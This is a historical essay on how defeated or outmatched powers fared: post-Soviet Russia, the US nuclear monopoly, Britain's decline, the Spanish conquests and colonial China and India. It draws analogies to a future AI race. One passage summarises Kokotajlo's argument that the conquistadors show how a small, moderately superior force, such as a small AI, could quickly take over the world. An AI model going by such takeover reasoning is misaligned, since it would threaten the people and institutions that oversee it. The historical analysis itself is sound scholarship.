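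A rough calculation shows how much Western advice could have contributed to the deaths. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* reports that Russia's rate of premature death among men rose from 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 to 1,875 in 1994. If fast privatisation raised death rates throughout Russia by 21 per cent, the highest estimate from the towns, the 1994 rate would have been about 1,550 without it, so more than half of the rise would still have happened. With Stuckler and colleagues' estimate of 12.8 per cent, over 70 per cent of the rise would still have happened. Western advisers can't fairly take all the blame for the rest, because privatisation was a Russian policy, so their share of the rise is probably much smaller.

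The Baltic states support this conclusion. Western governments welcomed them and never treated them as defeated enemies, but male life expectancy still fell by 4.6 years in Estonia, 4.5 in Latvia and 4.2 in Lithuania. They shared Russia's Soviet past, including the anti-alcohol campaign and the sudden end of the planned economy.

A stronger charge against the West is that it could have prevented some of the suffering and didn't.

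### What the West gave and withheld

West Germany was the first to pay, promising the Soviet Union 12 billion marks in September 1990, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, mostly to house and move the troops leaving East Germany. In April 1992 the large Western economies announced a package of 24 billion dollars for Russia. Six billion of this was for a rouble stabilisation fund that never came into operation, and much of the rest consisted of export credits and postponed debt payments. The IMF lent Russia about 20 billion dollars between 1992 and 1999. In July 1998 it sent 4.8 billion as part of a rescue, and a month later Russia devalued the rouble and defaulted on its domestic debt. Most of Russia's help came as loans, unlike Marshall aid, which was mostly grants.

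Western creditors were also less generous with Russia than with some of its former allies. Russia took over the whole Soviet foreign debt, roughly 100 billion dollars, in return for Soviet property abroad. Western governments postponed payments several times but did not cancel the debt, though in 2000 private banks wrote off about a third of what Russia owed them. Poland's creditor governments had agreed in 1991 to halve its debt to them, about the same reduction West Germany got in 1953.

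Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised both Poland and Russia, argues that the West refused Russia the help that had made Poland's reforms work. His critics answer that in 1992 the Russian government didn't control the central bank, which was printing money for failing factories, so much of any extra aid would have ended up abroad. Both could be right, because more money in early 1992 might have paid pensions and wages for a year or two without rescuing the reforms.

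The West gave the most help where Russian weakness frightened it. Under a law that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar sponsored in 1991, the United States spent several hundred million dollars a year to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. The programme paid for guarded railway wagons, storage sites and civilian work for weapons scientists, and over two decades it helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent all their nuclear warheads to Russia. The United States paid to help its defeated rival collect them because it thought stolen or abandoned warheads would be more dangerous.

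### The argument over NATO

In February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker went to Moscow to seek Soviet consent to German reunification. He spoke of "iron-clad guarantees" that NATO would not move eastward. He told Gorbachev that it would move "not one inch" (editor's introduction to Herbst, Zelikow and colleagues, 2024, in *European Security, NATO–Russia Relations, and the Post–Cold War Order*). The treaty on Germany that followed in September kept foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany, but it did not mention NATO membership for any other country.

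Shifrinson (2016) argues in *Deal or No Deal* that the United States informally pledged to the Soviet Union not to enlarge NATO, and that this pledge helped persuade Gorbachev to accept a united Germany inside the alliance. Sarotte, in a 2014 *Foreign Affairs* article, disagrees that Gorbachev ever obtained a promise. In her account, Bush's advisers let Gorbachev see that they were divided in early February, but by the end of the month they had united behind an offer of West German money "and little else".

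The two scholars agree on most of what Baker said but disagree about whether a spoken offer still counted after the American position changed. In Maass and Shifrinson (2017), *Correspondence*, the political scientist Richard Maass accepts that American leaders made the offer, but objects that this does not settle whether the United States was wrong to enlarge NATO later or whether enlargement caused the subsequent conflict with Russia.

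Gorbachev's bargaining position was much stronger in February 1990 than it would ever be again. He had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany and a legal right to withhold consent to reunification. Once he had agreed and the troops had started to leave, Russia had little left to trade for a written promise. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and seven more countries, including the Baltic states, followed in 2004. Russia did get some concessions. In 1997 NATO said it had no plans to put nuclear weapons in new member states or to station large combat forces there permanently, and Russia joined the Group of Seven's summits. But Russia had no veto over who joined NATO. A country losing an AI race might have even less time to use its remaining bargaining power to get terms that the winner would suffer for breaking.

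### The peoples the Soviet Union had ruled

About 400 million people lived in the Soviet Union and its six European allies in 1989, only 147 million of them in Russia. The other 250 million or so were on the losing side mainly because Moscow had ruled them or kept their governments in power, and many of them saw Moscow's defeat as a liberation.

Poland gained the most obvious benefits. Before 1989 its government could not leave the Soviet alliance or hold free elections without risking an invasion. By 1999 it had chosen its own allies, and in 2004 it joined the European Union. Poland's economy shrank at first but regained its 1989 output by about 1996. On Maddison's estimates, income per person rose from 5,100 dollars in 1990 to 10,200 in 2008, while Russia's rose only from 7,800 to 9,100. Poland also largely escaped the mortality crisis. Brainerd and Cutler point out that cheaper fruit and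 vegetables improved diets in eastern Europe, and that Poland's minimum wage was still 34 per cent of the average wage in 2001.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had been independent between the world wars, regained their independence in 1991 after half a century of Soviet rule. They suffered much deeper recessions than Poland, and many of their men died early, but within 15 years they were democracies with far higher incomes than in Soviet times. However, Estonia and Latvia did not automatically give citizenship to most people who had settled there under Soviet rule, which left hundreds of thousands of Russian speakers stateless.

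Other former republics gained less from independence. Ukraine's official output fell even further than Russia's. A civil war in Tajikistan killed tens of thousands of people, Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over Nagorno-Karabakh, and most of Central Asia stayed under authoritarian rule. Chechens inside Russia also declared independence, but Russia fought two wars to stop them.

How much "the Soviet side" lost therefore depends on who is counted. The Soviet government lost everything, Russians lost income and years of life but gained elections and the right to travel, and Poles gained on all three measures. The people of a country that loses an AI race might also fare differently from their government, and a minority that the government oppressed might even welcome the loss.

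### Recovery and the use of force

Russia's economy grew by about 7 per cent a year between 1999 and 2008. The devaluation had made Russian goods cheaper, and the price of oil rose from about 13 dollars a barrel in 1998 to almost 100 in 2008. Official output regained its 1990 level in about 2007. If it had grown by only 2 per cent a year since 1990, it would have been 40 per cent higher by 2007. Russia therefore did not return to its earlier growth path within the 15 to 20 years that Organski and Kugler observed.

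Male life expectancy took longer to recover. By Brainerd and Cutler's figures, it had climbed back to 61.3 years by 1998, but after that year's financial crisis it fell again, to 58.5 in 2002. *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* (Timonin, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) reports that it rose by 6.6 years between 2003 and 2014. It passed its 1989 level only in about 2012. Stricter rules on the production and sale of alcohol from 2006 may have helped, according to *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'*.

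The Russian government used part of its oil income to pay off foreign debt early and rebuild its army. Russia fought a short war with Georgia in 2008, annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Some Western scholars blame NATO enlargement, especially the alliance's 2008 statement that Georgia and Ukraine would one day become members. Others think Russia's leaders never accepted its neighbours' independence and would have attacked them anyway. The record fits either view, because Russia has invaded neighbours outside NATO but none that had joined.

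Ukraine had given up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in Budapest in 1994 promising to respect its borders. Unlike Baker's words to Gorbachev, that promise was in writing, but it obliged nobody to fight for Ukraine if a signatory broke it.

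## What happened to powers that fell behind without being beaten in a war?

The Soviet Union and Britain each fell far behind the United States without losing a war to it. Only the United States had atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe in those years and then built its own bomb. Britain, the world's leading power in the nineteenth century, lost that position to the United States. It also lost its empire and much of its freedom to act alone, but by 1973 its people were about twice as rich as in 1938. Both cases resemble a technology race more closely than a world war does, though in neither did the leader gain a decisive strategic advantage.

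### A monopoly of very few bombs

The US Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count. A megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | American atomic bombs | Combined power in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
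| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

A separate series in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* has higher figures, rising from 6 bombs in 1945 to 235 in 1949, but it also shows a very small stockpile before 1948. Hardly anyone knew these numbers at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control. He asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and complained that only a few officials knew.

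In April 1947 the American stockpile held parts for perhaps seven atomic bombs but no complete weapon. In 1948 the air force had only about 30 bombers that could carry them. General Curtis LeMay, the new head of the bomber force, ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, and no crew completed it as planned.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) shows that American planners saw the atomic bomb as a stronger version of the bombing that had wrecked German and Japanese industry. They did not expect it to win a war by itself. Their first plan, Pincher, combined atomic attacks with preparations for a ground invasion of the Soviet Union. By 1949 the current plan was Trojan, which called for attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days and required 133 bombs, more than twice the official count for 1948.

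In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a committee of American officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) concluded that those attacks could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But the committee expected that the Soviet government would not surrender and that most of its people would become more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into western Europe and the Middle East, although they would later run short of fuel. All these findings assumed that every bomb reached its target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, treated the psychological predictions as no more than informed opinion. But those predictions are believable, because the Soviet Union had just endured far heavier losses against Germany without giving in.

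Soviet planners expected much the same war. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, both sides thought American bombing would fail to stop a Soviet offensive in Europe. The Americans expected to fight their way back onto the continent afterward, as they had in 1944.

### Why Moscow refused the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect every country. No government could use its veto in the United Nations Security Council to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs in stages as the controls took effect. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the order of these steps was a central dispute, because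 the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before any agreement on controls.

The American Baruch Plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories and stop its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States disarmed, its scientists would have known how to build more. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for preserving the monopoly. Documents from Stalin's papers in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then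 kept the plan from going further.

Better terms would probably not have changed Stalin's mind. He had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb two weeks after Hiroshima. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviet Union at the UN, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, because Stalin understood that Truman would keep his. Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility*, counts Baruch's appointment among Truman's mistakes, but a more flexible negotiator would have faced the same problem.

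The plan is therefore only modest evidence of American generosity. The United States offered to share control of its most powerful technology, but on a timetable that let it keep its lead until everyone else had complied. Stalin expected to catch up within a few years, so he had little reason to accept. A country with no hope of catching up might have taken the offer.

### Calls for a preventive war

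Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. Quester's *Nuclear monopoly* sets out their argument that a one-sided war with primitive atomic bombs might prevent a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, better known as a left-wing opponent of war, argued for threatening Stalin with war before the Soviet Union had the bomb. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of Quester's book, explains that Russell would have been prepared to carry out the threat. The advocates Quester lists also include Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project.

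The proposal for preventive war reached President Truman in the report of a board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. The board argued that only offensive measures could reliably protect the country from a surprise atomic attack, and that the United States should change its definition of aggression. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs bracketed the passages on preventive war, sent the report to Truman and left the decision to him. Truman, who later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace," never adopted the idea.

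The most public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. When General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended a preventive war in an interview, the head of the air force removed him from his post.

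### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs is enough to explain why the United States did not attack in 1946 or 1947, but the shortage was partly a choice. Many scientists left the weapons laboratory after the war, and the stockpile grew by only four bombs between 1946 and 1947. A government that intended to attack would have built bombs faster. The stockpile grew more than tenfold in 1948 and 1949, with better designs and more regular production.

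Intelligence was also poor. Planners relied heavily on old maps and on aerial photographs that the German air force had taken during the war. They knew too little about the Soviet bomb project to destroy it with a few well-aimed strikes, so a war to preserve the monopoly would have meant attacking the whole country. Quester himself judged that a preventive war would have been much less than a "once-and-for-all solution", because a surviving Soviet state could have tried again to build a bomb.

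Before it had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union could still retaliate with its army. If the United States had attacked, its allies in western Europe would have faced a Soviet invasion, and Harmon's committee had found that bombing would not prevent it. That threat remained throughout the American atomic monopoly, however many bombs the United States built.

Truman also hated the weapon. In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, his defence secretary asked him to hand the bombs over to the armed forces. Truman refused, saying that the bomb "is used to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" (Wellerstein, 2025). That month he sent bombers to Europe as a warning, but they could not carry atomic bombs. In September he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to order an atomic attack, but would do so if necessary. His revulsion made him unlikely to start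 an atomic war, but he might still have used the bomb in a war that the Soviet Union started.

Quester attributes the restraint more to the country than to the president. In his view, a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, also concludes that moral aversion to starting a war was probably the most important reason for restraint. The United States had burned dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, so the aversion must have been to starting a war rather than to killing civilians in one. Voters also wanted their soldiers home. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million in 1947, which left too few to occupy the Soviet Union.

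Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take longer to build a bomb than it did. *Winning and Losing the Nuclear Peace* reports that most experts expected it to take four or five years, but Groves and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen wartime research, said about 20. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

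The historian Marc Trachtenberg gives more weight to the military balance than to conscience. His essay *A Wasting Asset* covers 1949 to 1954, when American leaders knew that their lead would be worth less as the Soviet arsenal grew. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, argues that NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, aimed to build overwhelming strength that would force the Soviet Union to retreat. The military balance did not shift until late 1952, when Truman was about to leave office. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his work, Trachtenberg holds that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have thought.

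These later years are a better test of American restraint than the years of monopoly. By 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons, probably about ten times as many as the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower privately asked that year whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His government formally rejected preventive war in late 1954. But by then the Soviet Union could have dropped atomic bombs on western Europe, so fear may have mattered as much as conscience. Every explanation for restraint applied at least partly in the same years, so it is impossible to tell whether any one would have been enough by itself.

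### Why the monopoly was not decisive

The main objection to drawing comfort from the American nuclear monopoly is that the United States never had the power to dictate terms. A decisive winner could disarm its rival with little loss or risk, whereas the United States would have had to start a third world war and might have lost most of Europe. Its restraint therefore doesn't show what a country would do if it could disarm its rival with almost no losses.

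Stalin did not behave like the leader of a beaten country. Holloway describes a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness", in which Stalin refused to compromise because he feared that any weakness would invite more pressure. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviets blockaded Berlin four months later. The American bomb probably made Stalin more careful about starting a major war, but it won the Americans few concessions. Ordinary Soviet people suffered for some of this defiance, since the government poured resources into building its own bomb while a famine killed about a million of them in 1946 and 1947.

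If AI could disarm a nuclear power, as some scenarios suppose, the country using it would face no equivalent of the shortage of bombs, the missing targets and the Soviet army that restrained the United States during its nuclear monopoly. Moral aversion and public opinion would remain as restraints, but the evidence for their strength comes largely from one president, Truman. In Ross's summary, Wellerstein thinks the atomic age might have been far more destructive if Truman had given the military control of the bomb earlier.

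### How Britain came to depend on the United States

American output overtook Britain's in the early 1870s and was more than twice as large by 1913. Around 1900 Britain gave way to the United States in several disputes in the Americas, partly because it was more worried about Germany. The two world wars then turned Britain's gradual relative decline into dependence on the United States.

The United States bargained hard even when Britain was fighting for survival. In September 1940 it traded 50 old destroyers for 99-year rights to bases on British territory in the western Atlantic. Britain paid for most other supplies with gold and by selling its American investments, until it had almost run out of both. From March 1941 the United States stopped demanding cash for supplies provided under the Lend-Lease programme, and the British Empire eventually received about 30 billion dollars' worth.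 In return Britain promised to work towards ending discrimination in trade. American negotiators wanted to dismantle imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the empire. The US Treasury also tried to limit Britain's gold and dollar reserves, which kept Britain dependent on American help.

Truman ended Lend-Lease in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender. Britain had lost about a quarter of its national wealth, and its exports were far below their pre-war level. Keynes went to Washington on Britain's behalf hoping for a gift, and came back with a loan of 3.75 billion dollars at 2 per cent interest, plus 650 million to settle the Lend-Lease account, repayable over 50 years from 1951.

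Britain could easily afford the loan repayments, which were about a third of 1 per cent of its output in 1951, but it struggled to meet the loan's main condition. It had to let foreigners exchange the pounds they earned from trade for dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. Britain began the exchange on 15 July 1947, but so many people wanted dollars that the government suspended it five weeks later, when much of the loan was already gone. The United States accepted the suspension, and Marshall aid began the next year.

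Britain also lost access to the new technology. Holloway notes that Britain had set aside its own atomic project in 1943 to join the American one as a junior partner. The McMahon Act of 1946 then stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952. When the United States resumed close cooperation in 1958, Britain already had hydrogen bombs, and the United States had much less to hide from it.

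### Suez and the end of empire

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company, whose largest shareholder was the British government. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel to attack Egypt, and their troops landed in early November. US President Eisenhower demanded that they stop because he feared the invasion would push Arab countries towards the Soviet Union.

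Financial pressure was enough to force Britain out of Egypt in 1956. Britain lost about an eighth of its gold and dollar reserves in November alone as investors sold pounds. The United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw, then backed a $1.3 billion package. The last British and French troops left in December. Britain kept its elected government and its army, but learned that it could not fight a substantial war against American wishes.

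Britain was also losing its empire. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, and most of Britain's African colonies followed between 1957 and 1968. The number of people under British rule outside the United Kingdom fell from about 700 million in 1945 to 5 million in 1965. American governments generally disliked the empire, but nationalist movements and Britain's shortage of money did more to end it. Washington sometimes wanted the British to stay, and objected in 1968 when Britain decided to withdraw its forces from most of Asia.

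Britain's decline brought self-government to most of those 700 million people, but it also brought terrible violence in some places. The partition of India displaced at least 12 million people and killed between several hundred thousand and two million. Measures of how well people in Britain lived don't include those deaths.

### Richer with less power

Maddison's estimates, again in 1990 dollars and rounded to the nearest hundred, show how British incomes changed as the country's power declined.

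| Income per person | Britain | United States | Britain as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 3,300 | 2,500 | 132% |
| 1913 | 5,000 | 5,300 | 94% |
| 1938 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 98% |
| 1950 | 6,800 | 9,600 | 71% |
| 1973 | 12,000 | 16,600 | 72% |

British incomes fell behind American ones mainly between 1938 and 1950, when the war and its aftermath strained Britain's economy and American output rose sharply. From 1950 to 1973, Britain lost most of its remaining empire, but its income per person kept pace with America's. Men's life expectancy in England and Wales rose from about 59 years in the early 1930s to 66 in the early 1950s and 69 in the early 1970s.

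The years just after the Second World War were hard in Britain, and food rationing lasted until 1954. Britain's economy also grew more slowly than those of West Germany, France and Japan. American dominance can't explain the slower growth, because West Germany and Japan depended on the United States even more.

### Language, alliance and a common enemy

A shared language and many personal ties helped British and American officials work together, especially on intelligence. But the two countries had fought each other in the War of 1812, and the US Army kept a plan for another war with Britain until 1939. Despite the shared language, Keynes did not get the gift he sought from the United States, and the Suez expedition failed.

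The alliance made more difference. British bases and troops were useful to the United States, so it had good reasons not to let Britain collapse. The common enemy probably mattered most. Language and friendship were much the same in 1945 as in 1948, but American terms became far more generous as fear of the Soviet Union grew. Many members of Congress voted for the loan in July 1946 because of that fear. The same fear hurt Britain over Suez, when Eisenhower decided that supporting it would help Moscow.

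Falling behind reduced Britain's influence and freedom of action far more than its welfare, and the American nuclear monopoly had little effect on all three for the Soviet Union. But Britain was a useful ally, and the Soviet Union could have inflicted heavy losses on any attacker. Both countries also avoided war with the United States. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 rivalries since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war, though critics dispute some of his cases. The four that did not include Britain's replacement by the United States and the Cold War.

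## How were peoples treated when the other side was far better armed?

Peoples whose enemies had far better weapons suffered some of the worst defeats in history. The native population of the Americas fell by at least three-quarters after Europeans arrived, and the economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, calculates that Europeans had gained control of 84 per cent of the globe by 1914. But China, Japan and Siam (now Thailand) kept their own governments, as did Ethiopia until 1936. Iraq's government survived a crushing defeat in 1991, then fell to the same enemy in 2003.

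### How small forces conquered Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec Empire. The empire's tributary provinces had as many as 20 million people, according to *Mexico. The Colonial Era* (Knight, 2002). In 1532 Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor Atahualpa peace, ambushed him and took him hostage, and later ruled through puppet emperors. The Spanish needed another 40 years to defeat the last resistance.

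In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo adds a third case, Afonso de Albuquerque's capture of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He concludes that a small force whose technology and strategy are better, "but not that much better", can quickly conquer a large region. He was asking whether a small AI could take over the world, but his argument also suggests that a human winner of an AI race might need less of a lead than people assume.

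The military historian Bret Devereaux thinks the gap was much wider than that. In ACOUP's *Collections* (2021), he puts Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in military technology, though often not in other fields. Steel, horses or disciplined formations would each probably have been enough, and a Roman legion that could cross the Atlantic would have had many of the same advantages. If Devereaux is right, Mexico and Peru show what a very large lead can do but are a poor guide to the effects of a small one. Albuquerque, whose enemies did have cannons, captured ports rather than empires.

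Historians also object to the picture of a few hundred men defeating an empire, which Restall includes among the myths in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. The archaeologist David Carballo, in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), says the conquest would have been impossible without allies such as the Tlaxcalans, who had resisted the Mexica for decades and gave Cortés soldiers, food and a refuge.

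Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial and counts skill at winning them over as part of the conquistadors' advantage. But the need for allies makes the precedent narrower. Cortés joined a war between native states and ended up in charge of both sides. A small group with a moderate lead might do the same to a divided country, but would find it harder against a united one.

The allies also failed to foresee the direct rule that Spain imposed. Carballo explains that Mexican empires usually demanded tribute and left conquered cities to run themselves, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect Spain to do otherwise.

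### What the Spanish took

The Spanish destroyed the Mexica state and its priesthood but left much of village life in place. Knight writes that most Spaniards wanted to live in towns off the work of Indian farmers, so they let villages manage many of their own affairs in return for tribute and obedience. Tlaxcala kept its land and native rulers as a reward for helping the Spanish. Peoples without a central government often held out longest. Cortés could take over the Mexica tribute rolls, but the Maya had no single empire to capture, and their last independent kingdom did not fall until 1697.

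The Spanish crown first granted conquerors the tribute and labour of whole villages. It began to restrict these grants in 1542 and later replaced them with labour drafts run by its own officials, as the University of Minnesota's *Encomenderos to corregidores* explains. Outright slavery also continued. W. W. Norton's *The Americas Join the Global Web* cites recent estimates that 2 to 4 million Native Americans were enslaved between 1500 and 1800.

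The best-measured of the labour drafts is the *mita*, which ran from 1573 to 1812 in what are now Peru and Bolivia. More than 200 communities had to send a seventh of their men each year, mostly to the silver mine at Potosí, for a third to a half of the normal wage. Colonial officials hid Indians from the census to exploit them privately, so the old population counts are unreliable. Carpio and Guerrero (2021), in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, counted surnames instead. Spanish priests gave people surnames at mass baptisms after the conquest. When every man in a family died or left, its surname disappeared from the district, and later population growth did not bring it back.

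Carpio and Guerrero compared modern districts just inside the boundary of the *mita* with similar ones just outside it, and found over a third fewer surnames inside (47 log points). They regard this as a lower limit for the fall in population. Some of the missing men fled rather than died. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, used the same boundary and found that households inside it still consumed about 25 per cent less two centuries after the *mita* ended. Stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among children there.

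### How much of the collapse was disease?

*The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* (Collen, Johar and colleagues, 2022) puts the fall in the native population at 75 to 95 per cent. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many people there were to begin with. Estimates run from 10 to 120 million, though Newson (1993) wrote that few researchers would accept the highest.

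Disease probably killed more people than war did. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) estimate in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in Mexico in 1519 and 1520, and that epidemics beginning in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million. They suspect the later epidemics were a local fever spread by rodents and made worse by drought, not a disease from Europe. Others have found evidence of *Salmonella*. Either way, more people may have died in these two epidemics, under Spanish rule, than in the smallpox outbreak during the conquest.

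How the conquerors treated people also mattered. Livi‐Bacci (2006) points out in *The Depopulation of Hispanic America after the Conquest* that the Taíno of the Caribbean were close to extinction before smallpox reached them in 1518, after years of forced labour and upheaval. In Peru, civil wars did the most damage in the first 20 years of Spanish rule. The Guaraní of Paraguay flourished despite repeated epidemics. Collen and colleagues consider the relative importance of disease and mistreatment unresolved, and it probably varied from place to place.

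The same uncertainty affects Kokotajlo's argument. Matthew Barnett replied that disease had shattered the chain of command in both empires, so the conquistadors defeated societies that were already collapsing. Kokotajlo added a caveat about "times of chaos", then withdrew it after reading three histories of the conquests. He notes that Cortés had seized the Mexica emperor and found allies before smallpox arrived, and that disease did not help Albuquerque. The smallpox deaths are little evidence of how the winner of an AI race would behave, because nobody in 1519 chose to spread the disease. The *mita* is better evidence because it was a policy that Spanish officials kept up for 239 years.

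### China's unequal treaties

China lost a series of wars to better armed powers after 1839 without losing its statehood. Britain won the First Opium War with steamships and better guns. In the treaties that followed, China gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to foreign trade, paid 21 million silver dollars and accepted low fixed tariffs of about 5 per cent. British subjects in China answered only to British courts. Other powers demanded the same privileges.

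After a second war, from 1856 to 1860, China opened more ports and legalised the opium trade. Russia used the crisis to take about a million square kilometres in the north-east. Foreigners ran the Chinese customs service, and by the early twentieth century there were dozens of treaty ports. In 1895 China lost Taiwan to Japan. In 1900 eight powers invaded to put down the Boxers, a violent movement against foreigners and Christians that the court had backed. They made China promise to pay 450 million taels of silver over 39 years, or 982 million with interest.

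The principal of the indemnity was probably about a tenth of China's yearly output, a smaller share than France paid after 1871. But the Chinese government collected very little tax, so the payments took roughly a fifth of its central revenue. The United States later returned part of its share to fund scholarships for Chinese students. China regained control of its tariffs around 1930, and Britain and the United States gave up their separate courts in China in 1943.

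On Maddison's estimates, Chinese income per person fell from about 600 dollars in 1820 to 550 in 1913, or from roughly a third of the British level to about a ninth. Foreign powers don't bear all the blame. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war that lasted from 1850 to 1864, killed perhaps 20 million people or more, far more than all the foreign invasions of the nineteenth century. But defeat by Britain had weakened the government that the rebels fought.

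### Conquest or competition?

While Europe was winning these wars, its factories were taking over markets that Indian and Chinese craftsmen had supplied for centuries. The economic historian Paul Bairoch made the best-known estimates of each country's percentage share of world manufacturing. His figures for India include today's Pakistan and Bangladesh.

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1830 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
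|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 24.5 | 19.7 | 17.6 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 29.8 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 1.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |

Bairoch estimated that Indian manufacturing per person fell by about six-sevenths between 1750 and 1900, which suggests that India's share did not fall only because others grew faster. The figures for the eighteenth century are rough guesses.

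The timing suggests that machines caused most of the decline. The East India Company conquered most of India between 1757 and 1820, yet India's share fell by only about a quarter between 1750 and 1830. It fell by more than four-fifths in the next 50 years, as cheap machine-made cloth arrived. Spinning machines cut the price of British cotton yarn by 93 per cent between 1785 and 1825, according to *Why Europe* (Cambridge University Press, 2026), and hand spinners could not match that. The economists David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson attribute the earlier decline to the break-up of the Mughal Empire, which hurt farming and made food, and therefore labour, more expensive.

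China, which was never a colony, offers a crude comparison. In 1900 it still had about 19 per cent of its 1750 share, whereas India had 7 per cent. Industrial competition alone would probably have ruined most Indian weavers, but conquest also took away the usual defence of high tariffs. The United States and Germany built up their industries behind such tariffs, while Britain kept India's market open and in the 1890s even taxed Indian cloth to offset a small import duty. China couldn't raise its tariffs either, so the comparison understates the harm done by losing self-rule.

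Conquest also caused harm that manufacturing figures don't measure. Famine killed between 5 and 8 million Indians from 1876 to 1878, while the colonial government went on exporting grain and kept relief to a minimum.

Europeans took about nine-tenths of Africa, most of it between 1880 and 1914, once quinine protected them from malaria and machine guns made resistance in open battle hopeless. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army lost about 50 men and killed more than 10,000. In King Leopold's Congo, forced rubber collection, hunger and disease may have killed millions, though nobody can say how many because there was no earlier census. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, General Lothar von Trotha ordered his troops to shoot every Herero man they found, and by 1908 the Germans had killed more than half of the Herero.

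### A second Great Divergence?

Historians call the widening gap between industrial countries and the rest the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026), the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the American president, asked whether AI would cause another. The forecasts it collected of how much AI will raise output range from about 1 to 45 per cent, mostly over ten years. The White House asked the same question in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (April 2026).

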